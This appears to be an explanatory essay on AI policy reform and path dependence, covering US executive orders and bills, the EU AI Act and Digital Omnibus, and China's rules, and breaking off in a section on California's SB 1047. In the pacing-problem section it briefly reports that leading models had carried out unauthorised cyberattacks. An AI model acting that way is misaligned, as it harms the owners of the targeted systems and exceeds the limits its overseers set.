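# Incremental and Transformative Reform of AI and Security Policy under Path Dependence

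## Keeping, adjusting or overhauling AI policy

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders, budgets and public bodies through which a government promotes, uses and restrains artificial intelligence. Governments that expect advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable or autonomous than today's, have to decide whether to keep, adjust or overhaul their existing policy.

One such decision is who tests new models for dangerous abilities before release, and what happens if the tests find any. A powerful model may be able to break into computer networks or help someone build a biological weapon. The government could leave testing to the company that trained the model and ask for access before release. It could require the company to hire outside auditors and report their findings. Or it could require a license to train or release any model above a certain power.

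If a government now relies on voluntary testing, *continuation* would mean keeping its current laws, institutions and goals, with only routine administration. Compulsory audits would be an *incremental adjustment*, which makes a limited change to existing rules, budgets or bodies but leaves the basic arrangement in place, because the company would still decide when to release. Licensing would be a *transformative reform*, which changes the goals of policy, or who holds authority over AI and how much, whether at once or in steps.

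These labels describe how far a policy moves from its starting point. For a country that already licensed AI development, keeping the licences would be continuation and abolishing them would be transformative reform. The label also depends on the period studied. Béland and Powell, writing about social policy, follow Martin Seeleib-Kaiser in holding that an analysis of change needs both a time frame and categories for judging whether a development is significant.

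### Policy in December 2026

Federal AI policy in the United States starts from voluntary measures. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Officials finished the framework in August but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of the most capable models,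 but California and New York require frontier developers, the companies training those models, to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. The European Union has a binding AI Act, and Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) finds similar transparency and reporting requirements in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

### How large is a change?

The standard way to measure the size of a reform comes from *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 by the political scientist Peter Hall (1993). Hall divided a policy into its goals, the instruments used to pursue them, and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve financial hardship among the elderly, the instrument might be a pension and the setting would be the level of benefit.

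In a first-order change, a government adjusts only the settings of its existing instruments, as when British governments raised or lowered the minimum lending rate. In a second-order change, it adopts new instruments for much the same goals. Hall's examples include the "cash limits" on public spending that Britain adopted in 1976. A third-order change alters settings, instruments and the ranking of goals together. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian economics, which emphasized managing demand to protect employment, to monetarism, which put controlling inflation first.

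Hall also had a theory of how the largest changes happen. Policymakers work within a policy paradigm, a shared framework of ideas about what the problem is and which tools could solve it. First- and second-order changes leave the paradigm intact and do not automatically build up to a third-order change. A third-order change requires failures the paradigm cannot explain, and authority over the subject is likely to shift before the goals do. Baumgartner's *Ideas and Policy Change* (2013) casts doubt on this theory. It compared the distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found them so similar that a single process may produce all three orders of change, usually as marginal adjustments and occasionally as a fundamental change. Hall's scale still works as a measure of size, because proposals can be sorted by what they would alter without a theory of how they come about.

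Five American proposals from 2026 cover most of the scale. The smallest involves a first-order decision about how many days the government gets with a new model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the June order would have given it up to 90 days, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed version has 30.

Two bills are second-order. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican and Democratic members introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continually whether their precautions suffice. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), precautions suffice when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the goal is still to have the models. Anthropic, the developer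 of the Claude models, has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which also relies on outside evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ over who may stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Both bills reserve the power for near-term dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hall's scale places the two bills at the same level, though whether an official or a judge issues the order makes a considerable difference to a developer.

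The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, is even harder to classify. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to a covered model before its first release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the review period as 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The voluntary framework also sets a basic period of 30 days and has government experts examine the model. But under the bill, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. This would move the final decision from a company to an intelligence agency, which makes the bill a transformative reform even though its instrument is a modest extension of an existing one. A large exception would allow the company to release the model if the government misses its deadline.

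The June order commits the United States to promoting AI innovation and security together. Only the fifth proposal, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, clearly changes that goal. It would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has its rules and review processes running, and it carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

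### Size, speed and reversibility

A small change can be hard to undo. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official in charge could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Each increase would clearly be a first-order change. But if developers then learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold again.

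Broad measures, however, can be revoked in a day. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

Large policy changes can also happen through a series of smaller steps. The June order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for clearance before releasing it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount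 to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

The evidence for this pattern is limited to two companies' releases over one summer, and OpenAI formally agreed to its delay. Still, if the pattern holds, authority over when a model comes out has shifted a long way without a vote in Congress. It could shift back just as easily, since a later president could drop the practice. A contributor to the legal forum Just Security also argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

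### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Existing organisations slow most reforms down. *Institutional inertia* is their tendency to keep their routines, powers and budgets when conditions change. In November 2026, for example, some incoming committee leaders in Congress reportedly lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Inertia affects *political feasibility*, the chance that a government will adopt a proposal and carry it out, given who must agree and what they want.

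People who call a reform infeasible may mean that it cannot pass, that nobody could carry it out, or that it is unwise, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, but Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that their 56 of 100 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which the minority can use to block a bill, and the 67 needed to override a president's veto.

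The FRONTIER Act looks weak on the staff, money, legal powers and time needed to carry it out. The LessWrong post found that a single line in the definitions creates the office responsible for nearly everything in the bill. The new official would have 180 days to write the main rules, with no authorised funding and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft had given similar duties to an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical staff above the normal federal scale. Congress could fix these problems by amendment. But the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so it could plausibly pass in a form that no office could administer on time.

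To call a reform unwise is to object to its effects. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, warns that government licensing tends to become a barrier that protects established companies from new ones. If that is right, the objection would apply equally to a licensing law with 80 votes in the Senate and a fully staffed agency.

Winter and Bullock distinguish more carefully than most between objecting that a policy is bad and objecting that it is politically unrealistic. They think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development, or a moratorium on building data centres, would be bad policy. In April 2026 they also wrote that such measures had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe, and they urged readers who disagreed on the merits to support more modest steps anyway. Their political argument has dated faster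 than their argument on the merits. By the end of November, Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill, and voters had passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. This is not yet a treaty or a national moratorium, and the forecast may still hold, but it shows how far the politics can shift in seven months. The elections gave no new information about whether a moratorium would do any good.

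The charges also interact, because making a proposal easier to pass can make it less effective. On the veto, Wiblin worries that the terms needed to win 67 senators might leave the rules too weak to be of much use.

### The pacing problem

Technology often advances too quickly for laws, regulators and courts to adapt in time, which scholars of regulation call the *pacing problem*. Winter and Bullock give two reasons why AI makes it worse. Even developers may not know at first what a new model can do, so lawmakers work from an incomplete description. AI systems also already write much of the code for their successors at some companies, which could speed up progress further while legislation takes as long as before.

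The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that two years earlier, people knew AI mainly for looking things up and generating images. By December 2026, the leading models were solving complex problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, but members of Congress had still not agreed on the core ideas for a law. Once passed, a law would take more time to put into practice. Had Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act on the day it was introduced, 23 July 2026, its main rules would not have been due until January 2027, and the verification organisations would still have needed licences before they could begin work. This delay is called *lead time*, the time between deciding to build an institution or power and being able to use it. Winter and Bullock expect it to run to years for AI, because governments must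 recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers.

Legislating early does not always work. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping early. The personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

The pacing problem affects each of the three options differently. Under continuation, a policy's wording stays the same while its effect changes. Under the June order, officials decide which models to cover by testing their cyber abilities, so a model whose main danger lay in biology would not qualify on that ground. Incremental adjustment can close such gaps if each amendment is finished before the next gap opens. A transformative reform could give an agency powers broad enough to need little amendment, but its designers would have to guess what future systems will be like. Wrong guesses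 would be hard to correct because, in Winter and Bullock's judgement, regulatory regimes are more path-dependent than people expect, and changing course can be difficult and costly once a government has committed itself to one approach.

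## How early policy choices constrain later ones

Winter and Bullock's claim that regulatory regimes are hard to leave rests on *path dependence*, an idea from economics that earlier steps make some later choices more likely and others harder. *Lock-in* is the strong case, in which changing course is so difficult that it rarely happens. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed the theory in the 1980s to explain how one technology can take over a market and keep it, even if it is not the best one.

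In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) applies economists' argument about increasing returns to politics. He defines path dependence as a process in which each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once plausible alternative keeps getting harder. Many writers use the term more loosely, to mean only that history matters.

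### Increasing returns

Over half of the world's railway routes have a gauge, or distance between the rails, of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from primitive coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the early modern railways. Most engineers have since favoured something broader, as Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. But a new railway gains much if its trains can run onto neighbouring lines, so new companies nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge. Each line that did so gave the next one more reason to do the same. Economists call this *increasing returns*, meaning that each user of a method gains more from it as more people use it.

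David gave three conditions for lock-in: the parts have to fit each other, the method is worth more when others use it, and the investment is hard to reverse. Railways meet all three. A railway almost never replaces its track and its wheels at the same time, so new parts have to fit the old ones, and the gauge stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced.

Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns, which Pierson applies to public institutions. All four could apply to a government office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The *set-up costs* of secure computers and specialist staff come at the beginning, so another test is cheap compared with founding a rival office. Through *learning*, the staff get better at testing and developers get better at preparing for it. *Coordination* makes the office more valuable when auditors, insurers and foreign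 regulators design their procedures to fit with its tests. Finally, *expectations* can be self-fulfilling, since a developer who thinks the office will last will spend money on meeting its requirements, and then has a reason to want it to last.

Some of these investments are easy to overlook because they are habits. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment. A ministry that replaced its testing office but kept the building would still lose the office's forms, shared vocabulary and knowledge of whom to call.

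### A worked example with an urn

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of how early choices constrain later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Sequences of draws with the same number of reds and blues are equally likely, whatever their order. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) demonstrates this with four draws. Three reds followed by a blue have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. A blue followed by three reds has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. Three reds and a blue can come in four orders, so the chance of exactly three reds is 4/20, or 1/5. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also 1/5 each. For any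 number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so in the long run red's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The colour drawn first ends in the majority with probability 3/4. In the runs where red ends in the majority, its final share is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, so it averages 75%. Because the order of the draws does not affect their probability, the first draw is as likely to be red as any later one, so red also came first in 75% of those runs. The same is true of blue.

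An extra ball matters much less later on. Suppose the urn holds 50 balls of each colour and someone adds a red one. The chance of drawing red next rises only from 50% to 50.5%, and the chance that red ends in the majority is about 54%. Undoing an imbalance also takes more balls as the urn fills. Restoring equality takes one blue ball when the urn holds two reds and one blue, but 60 when it holds 80 reds and 20 blues.

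The Pólya urn produces lasting imbalance without full lock-in. If red settles at 80% of the balls, one draw in five will still be blue, however long the process runs. Each colour's chance of being drawn equals its share of the urn, so the leading colour has no advantage beyond its larger share.

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) adds a point at which people abandon their own preferences. In the model, half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In Puffert's numerical version, buyers get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Once either technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs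 the 2-point difference in taste, so every later buyer chooses it and extends its lead. With these numbers, one technology captures the market after an average of 441 buyers, but nobody can know in advance which it will be.

Arthur's model also shows why small incentives stop working. If A leads by 40, buyers who would otherwise prefer B get 2 points more from A, and the rest get 6 points more. A subsidy of 1 point for B would change nobody's choice, while a subsidy of 7 would move every new buyer to B. If the government had acted when the technologies were level, a subsidy of just over 2 points would have had the same effect.

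Two of Arthur's assumptions limit how far this applies to law. The first is that buyers choose once and never reconsider, whereas a legislature can repeal what it passed. The second is that the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they level off, Arthur notes, both technologies can coexist. A testing office's staff will eventually learn most of what there is to learn, so any later lock-in would have to come from the other sources.

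### Why politics may be more prone to it

Pierson expects increasing returns to be especially strong in politics for several reasons, one of which is that people cannot opt out of a law. Someone with a better product needs only funding and customers, while someone with a better law needs a majority and must obey the existing law until they have one.

Political groups are hard to start, and people are reluctant to join one unless they expect others to join too. Once a group exists, both problems shrink. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on the 58 voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of Americans (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least 50 years, and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. The sample leaves out groups that never became large, so it shows how long successful groups can last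 but not how often new ones survive. A policy can give groups something to organise around. A law that requires audits of AI companies, for instance, creates auditors who earn a living from audits and can lobby to keep the requirement.

Authority is another source of increasing returns, and Pierson treats it as distinct from Arthur's four. People who hold power can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more, so a small initial advantage may grow.

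Mistakes are also harder to notice and correct. A company that sells a bad product loses money, but a public programme has no comparable signal, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. Politicians have little reason to look that far ahead, because the disadvantages of changing course usually come immediately and the benefits arrive under a later government. In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with Social Security's long-term shortfall. Stockman declined to use political capital on a problem that somebody else would face in 2010.

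Lawmakers who know their opponents may soon be in office sometimes deliberately write rules that neither side can easily change. A government may also limit its own power so that people will believe its promises, as when a monarch accepts parliamentary control of taxes to reassure investors.

Pierson acknowledges that governments have one advantage over markets in escaping a path, because they can order everyone to move at once, as Britain did in its shift to the metric system. Pierson considers this a modest case, because the switch itself was fairly easy and the main difficulty was getting everyone to make it together. When the switch itself is hard, the power to give orders helps less.

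### What the critics dispute

A choice can last without having been a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that they think other economists have conflated, using the victory of the VHS video format over Beta as an example. If the formats were equally good, the early lead of VHS had lasting effects but did no harm, which they call first-degree path dependence. Path dependence is second-degree if Beta turned out to be better in ways that nobody could have foreseen. People may then regret the result, but they chose sensibly with what they knew. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error, in which people knew enough to identify a better option and had a feasible way to get it, but still ended up with the worse one.

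Liebowitz and Margolis argue that avoidable errors are rare in markets because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and 19 after 90 adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and 31 after 90. If each buyer considers only what the technology is worth now, everyone chooses A and nobody discovers how good B would have become. But a company that owned B could sell it below cost at the start and recover the money later.

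Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the most famous example of path dependence, the QWERTY keyboard. David had argued that typists remained stuck with QWERTY although the later Dvorak layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind this claim were dubious, and they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert points out that they left David's account of QWERTY's rise mostly unchallenged. In that account, early typing schools taught touch-typing only on QWERTY, so offices bought the machines their typists could use. QWERTY may well have won by historical accident and still have been nearly as good as Dvorak.

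Pierson replies that the market remedy has no close equivalent in politics. Nobody can patent a licensing system for AI, run it at a loss for ten years and then collect the profits. Pierson adds that even an unavoidable error can matter, because it can explain why two countries ended up with different laws. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior technologies in private markets, but conceded that less is known about other settings. Public policy is one of those settings, so their evidence from keyboards and video recorders does not settle the matter for AI law. Pierson's argument does not settle it either, because it gives reasons to expect lock-in but does not measure how common it is.

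Page raises a different objection, that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. One of Page's urns starts with a red, a maroon, a green and a brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Every colour therefore becomes less likely after it is drawn. Yet early draws have lasting effects, because counting maroon as red and brown as green makes this an ordinary Pólya urn. Different policies can support one another in a similar way. A law requiring tests of AI models may make a second testing law less likely by removing the need for it, while encouraging a profession of testers who make further safety rules easier to apply.

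Another of Page's urns starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, and drawing brown on the *t*-th draw adds 2ᵗ brown balls. Drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, so both have increasing returns, but brown always comes to dominate the urn. An observer who saw only the self-reinforcement might attribute the result to an early accident, even though it would have happened anyway.

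Limits on the alternatives can keep a policy in place as much as its own attractions can. Page illustrates this with American health insurance, an example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped companies from raising pay but not from improving benefits, so they competed for workers by offering health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it. Medical care then developed around employers' plans, which made individual plans harder to sustain.

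Politics also produces opposing reactions. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, the urn returns to an even split whatever happened early on. Page suggests that a victory for one political side can have this effect by mobilising the other. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual human disempowerment by AI for including only feedback loops that make matters worse. The November 2026 ballot measures against data centres look like the kind of opposing reaction that these accounts leave out.

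### Path dependence or a policy that still works?

A law may survive for 20 years because replacing it would be too expensive, because it works, or because its original supporters are still powerful enough to protect it. We can't tell from its age alone which explanation is right.

A policy's origins can help reveal whether path dependence is at work. If it is, there should have been another realistic option at the start, and something fairly small should have tipped the decision. Minutes, drafts and close votes can show this. If every serious participant wanted the same design, there was no realistic alternative.

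A stronger test of path dependence is whether a policy outlasts its original reason. A policy that lasts because it works should change or disappear when conditions no longer suit it, whereas a path-dependent policy should remain. The people who run the path-dependent policy should also be able to say what switching would cost. If governments without the same history face a similar problem and choose a different design, while those with the history keep the old one, inheritance explains the old design better than usefulness does. This comparison works best when the governments have not copied each other.

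If increasing returns keep a policy in place, abandoning it should become more disruptive as it ages. Researchers could track what companies have spent on compliance, how many other laws refer to the policy, and how many people have jobs that depend on it. If those numbers stay flat and the policy still survives every attempt at repeal, the more likely explanation is that its defenders have always had enough votes to keep it.

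Claims of permanent lock-in need still more evidence. Page cites a mathematical result, the ergodic theorem, which applies when a system has a fixed number of possible states, can get from any state to any other, and moves between them with probabilities that never change. The early history of such a system has no effect on its long-run pattern. Anyone who says a policy is locked in forever therefore has to show which of these conditions fails, for instance because some option has become impossible. For a government preparing for advanced AI, though, a ten-year delay may be as bad as a permanent one, and the theorem does not rule out a delay of that length.

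### The EU AI Act

The European Union had a ready model for its AI law. Since the 1980s, it has regulated goods such as toys and lifts by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. Manufacturers check their products against the requirements, sometimes with an outside body, before they put them on the market. National authorities then watch for dangerous goods. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, applied this system to AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit.

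The AI Act was still a proposal when *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) warned that the Act's institutions would *constrain or catalyse* later policy. Stix observed that existing market surveillance authorities would probably get wider duties, while growing demand would lead to new bodies for testing and certifying AI systems. Governments tend to turn to existing institutions when something unexpected happens, and new ones are hard to change once they are running. Stix thought these early decisions mattered more because even experts disagreed about where AI was heading. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) likewise suggests that early regulatory choices could have a lasting influence on who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. Both arguments extend general theories of institutions to AI, so they offer hypotheses about the AI Act without testing them.

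The product-safety template explains a good deal. The EU already had the authorities and procedures, companies knew how to use them, and AI built into a medical device or a machine would have to satisfy the existing product laws anyway. These correspond to the set-up costs, learning and coordination in Arthur's theory. A European AI agency was also a realistic alternative. The European Parliament had called for one in 2017 and again in 2019, and Stix thought one likely within ten years. The EU has so far settled for an AI Office inside the Commission and a board of member-state representatives.

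The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This approach fitted general-purpose models badly, because a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can serve almost any purpose. Negotiators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has additional duties. The AI Office supervises these models directly. After three years of work on the original design, the EU could still regulate something the design had left out, which counts against any strong claim of lock-in.

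The new chapter still resembles product law in that its duties apply to a model that a provider places on the EU market, rather than to the company as a whole. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its recitals exclude some models that a company uses only internally. A law aimed at companies could apply to any firm that spent more than a certain amount on AI research, whether or not it released anything. The distinction will matter more if developers keep their strongest models for themselves.

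The EU's focus on models probably owes less to its inherited product law than to what regulators could measure. Computing power was one of the few things they could measure before a model was finished, and the United States chose a similar trigger without the EU's inheritance. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He signed it a few weeks before EU negotiators settled their own threshold, so they may have borrowed the idea, which weakens the comparison. Product law better explains why the European duties begin when a model goes on the market.

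EU lawmakers expected parts of the AI Act to go out of date. The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold without a new law, whereas the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise that law's threshold. The Commission can also add new high-risk uses within areas already on the AI Act's list, such as education or employment. Parliament or the member states can block these changes. Adding a new area, or switching from regulating models to regulating companies, would need ordinary legislation. In Hall's terms, the EU made first-order changes easy but left larger ones about as hard as before.

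#### The Digital Omnibus

The first big revision of the EU's AI Act came sooner than lock-in would suggest. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than two years after the Act itself and six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI "nudification" apps from December 2026.

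Part of the delay came from the template's reliance on technical standards. Companies were supposed to show that they met the Act's broad requirements by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed their original target of April 2025. When the Commission proposed the postponement that November, it cited the late standards and member states' delays in appointing authorities.

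But the EU could have dealt with the missing standards without a delay, by letting the duties begin on time and having regulators enforce them leniently until the standards were ready. The politics had also changed since 2021. Winter and Bullock point to Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap with the United States and China. Such pressure would have favoured a delay under almost any regulatory design.

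The Omnibus is weak evidence for or against path dependence. It kept the Act's basic structure and mainly moved its dates, as believers in path dependence would expect, but a sceptic can answer that the EU changed a major law quickly when enough governments wanted to. Increasing returns are also compatible with easy changes at this stage, because the high-risk duties had not yet applied and few companies or auditors had built their work around them. A better test will come if the EU tries to replace the system several years after the duties begin. The delay may affect that test, because companies that prepared early gained little from doing so and those that waited have some reason to expect another extension.

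### China's piecemeal rules

China has regulated AI one application at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023, generative AI services in August 2023 and the labelling of AI-generated content in September 2025. The leading agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online content.

The rules on recommendation algorithms created a register in which companies must file details of any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules on synthetic media and generative AI reused it. Set-up costs and learning would predict this reuse, since the agency had already built the register and companies knew how to file. The agency's older job also helps to explain why the generative AI rules concentrate on content and on services offered to the public. They exempt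 organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

China and the EU both treat internal use of AI more lightly, although China's system grew out of content control and the EU's out of product safety. This may be because both governments want their AI industries to grow, and because a product on sale is easier to inspect than research inside a company.

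China's progress towards a general AI law has been slower. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan, which referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. In October 2025, the national legislature instead added an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The article covers research support, ethics and risk monitoring. China still had no general AI law when the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

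Existing institutions are one possible explanation for why China has no general AI law. With the register and the separate rules in place, such a law would add less than it would in a country starting from nothing, and it might force agencies to renegotiate who is in charge. The government may also prefer to keep its options open while the technology changes. Agency rules are quick to produce. The generative AI measures took about four months to go from public draft to legal force, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Chinese agencies can act this quickly because of powers they already had. But those powers stayed much the same throughout, so they cannot explain why the cabinet planned a general law in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it in 2025. Something that changed, such as the government's economic priorities or its view of the technology,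 is a more likely cause.

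## How small policy changes add up

China built its AI rules one application at a time, and the EU added its chapter on general-purpose models to a law designed for something else. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought governments make most policy in small steps like these and are often right to do so. His article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) starts from the textbook way to make a decision, in which officials rank all their goals, list every possible policy, predict the effects of each and pick the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem, because it takes more time and knowledge than anyone has. Officials instead make *successive limited comparisons*. They compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one, see what happens and choose again.

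### Muddling through

Suppose an official must choose whether AI companies have 72 hours or 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Under either deadline, the same companies would report the same kinds of incident to the same office. The shorter deadline gives the state up to 12 days' more warning, while the longer one gives the company time to find out what went wrong. The official only has to decide whether the earlier warning is worth a less complete report, not how much safety matters compared with innovation in general.

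Lindblom thought officials were right not to rank goals in general. People disagree about the ranking, and even one person's priorities depend on the situation. Someone may care a lot about faster reporting when companies report nothing, but much less once the deadline is three days. Without an agreed ranking, nobody can use one to show that a policy is best. Lindblom therefore judged a policy by whether people with different aims could agree on it.

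Officials who use Lindblom's method ignore a great deal, including every option far from current policy and many side effects. Lindblom relied on others to notice what one office missed. Most interests have an agency or pressure group that will complain when a decision harms them, and officials can take the complaint into account in their next decision.

Small steps also make errors easier to correct. A small step resembles earlier ones, so officials have some evidence of what it will do. They can check their prediction before going further and, if it was wrong, reverse the step fairly easily. A big reform has fewer precedents to learn from and leaves more to undo if it fails.

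Incremental reform works only if feedback arrives before the next decision, officials can reverse their mistakes, and the problem changes slowly enough for lessons from the last change to still apply. Yehezkel Dror, an early critic of Lindblom, added in 1964 that current policy must already be fairly satisfactory, since small variations on a bad policy will mostly be bad too.

### Four forms of gradual change

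Lindblom studied how officials make decisions. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) describes four ways institutions change as such decisions accumulate. *Layering* adds new rules to old ones. In *drift*, the rules stay the same but their effects change because conditions change. *Conversion* puts old rules to new uses, and *displacement* replaces old rules with new ones.

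Mahoney and Thelen expect the form of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rules can block a formal change, and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing those rules. Defenders can block a change more easily when they are *veto players* (people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change) or can influence one.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have wide discretion |
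|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

California's current AI safety law is a case of layering. The leading developers were already publishing policies for managing dangerous AI abilities when the state required them to in 2025. The law added a requirement to report to the government but left each company to write its own policy.

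The Biden administration tried conversion when it based a proposed AI reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The rule would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the legal basis, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's order. The use of export controls in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models is a more recent example of conversion.

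Mahoney and Thelen emphasise that ambiguity in rules makes conversion possible. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that precise procedures can also make it possible, because a new government can learn exactly which actions pass review and work within those limits. Peterson models governments that use AI in their own administration, so the argument applies to regulating AI companies only by analogy.

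Displacement happened in New York in March 2026, when the state repealed an AI safety law that the governor had signed three months earlier and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The old law had not yet taken effect, so few people had much stake in keeping it.

Drift is harder to spot because nothing changes on paper. The clearest AI example comes from a Californian bill that never became law.

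### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to have a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down before they started training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

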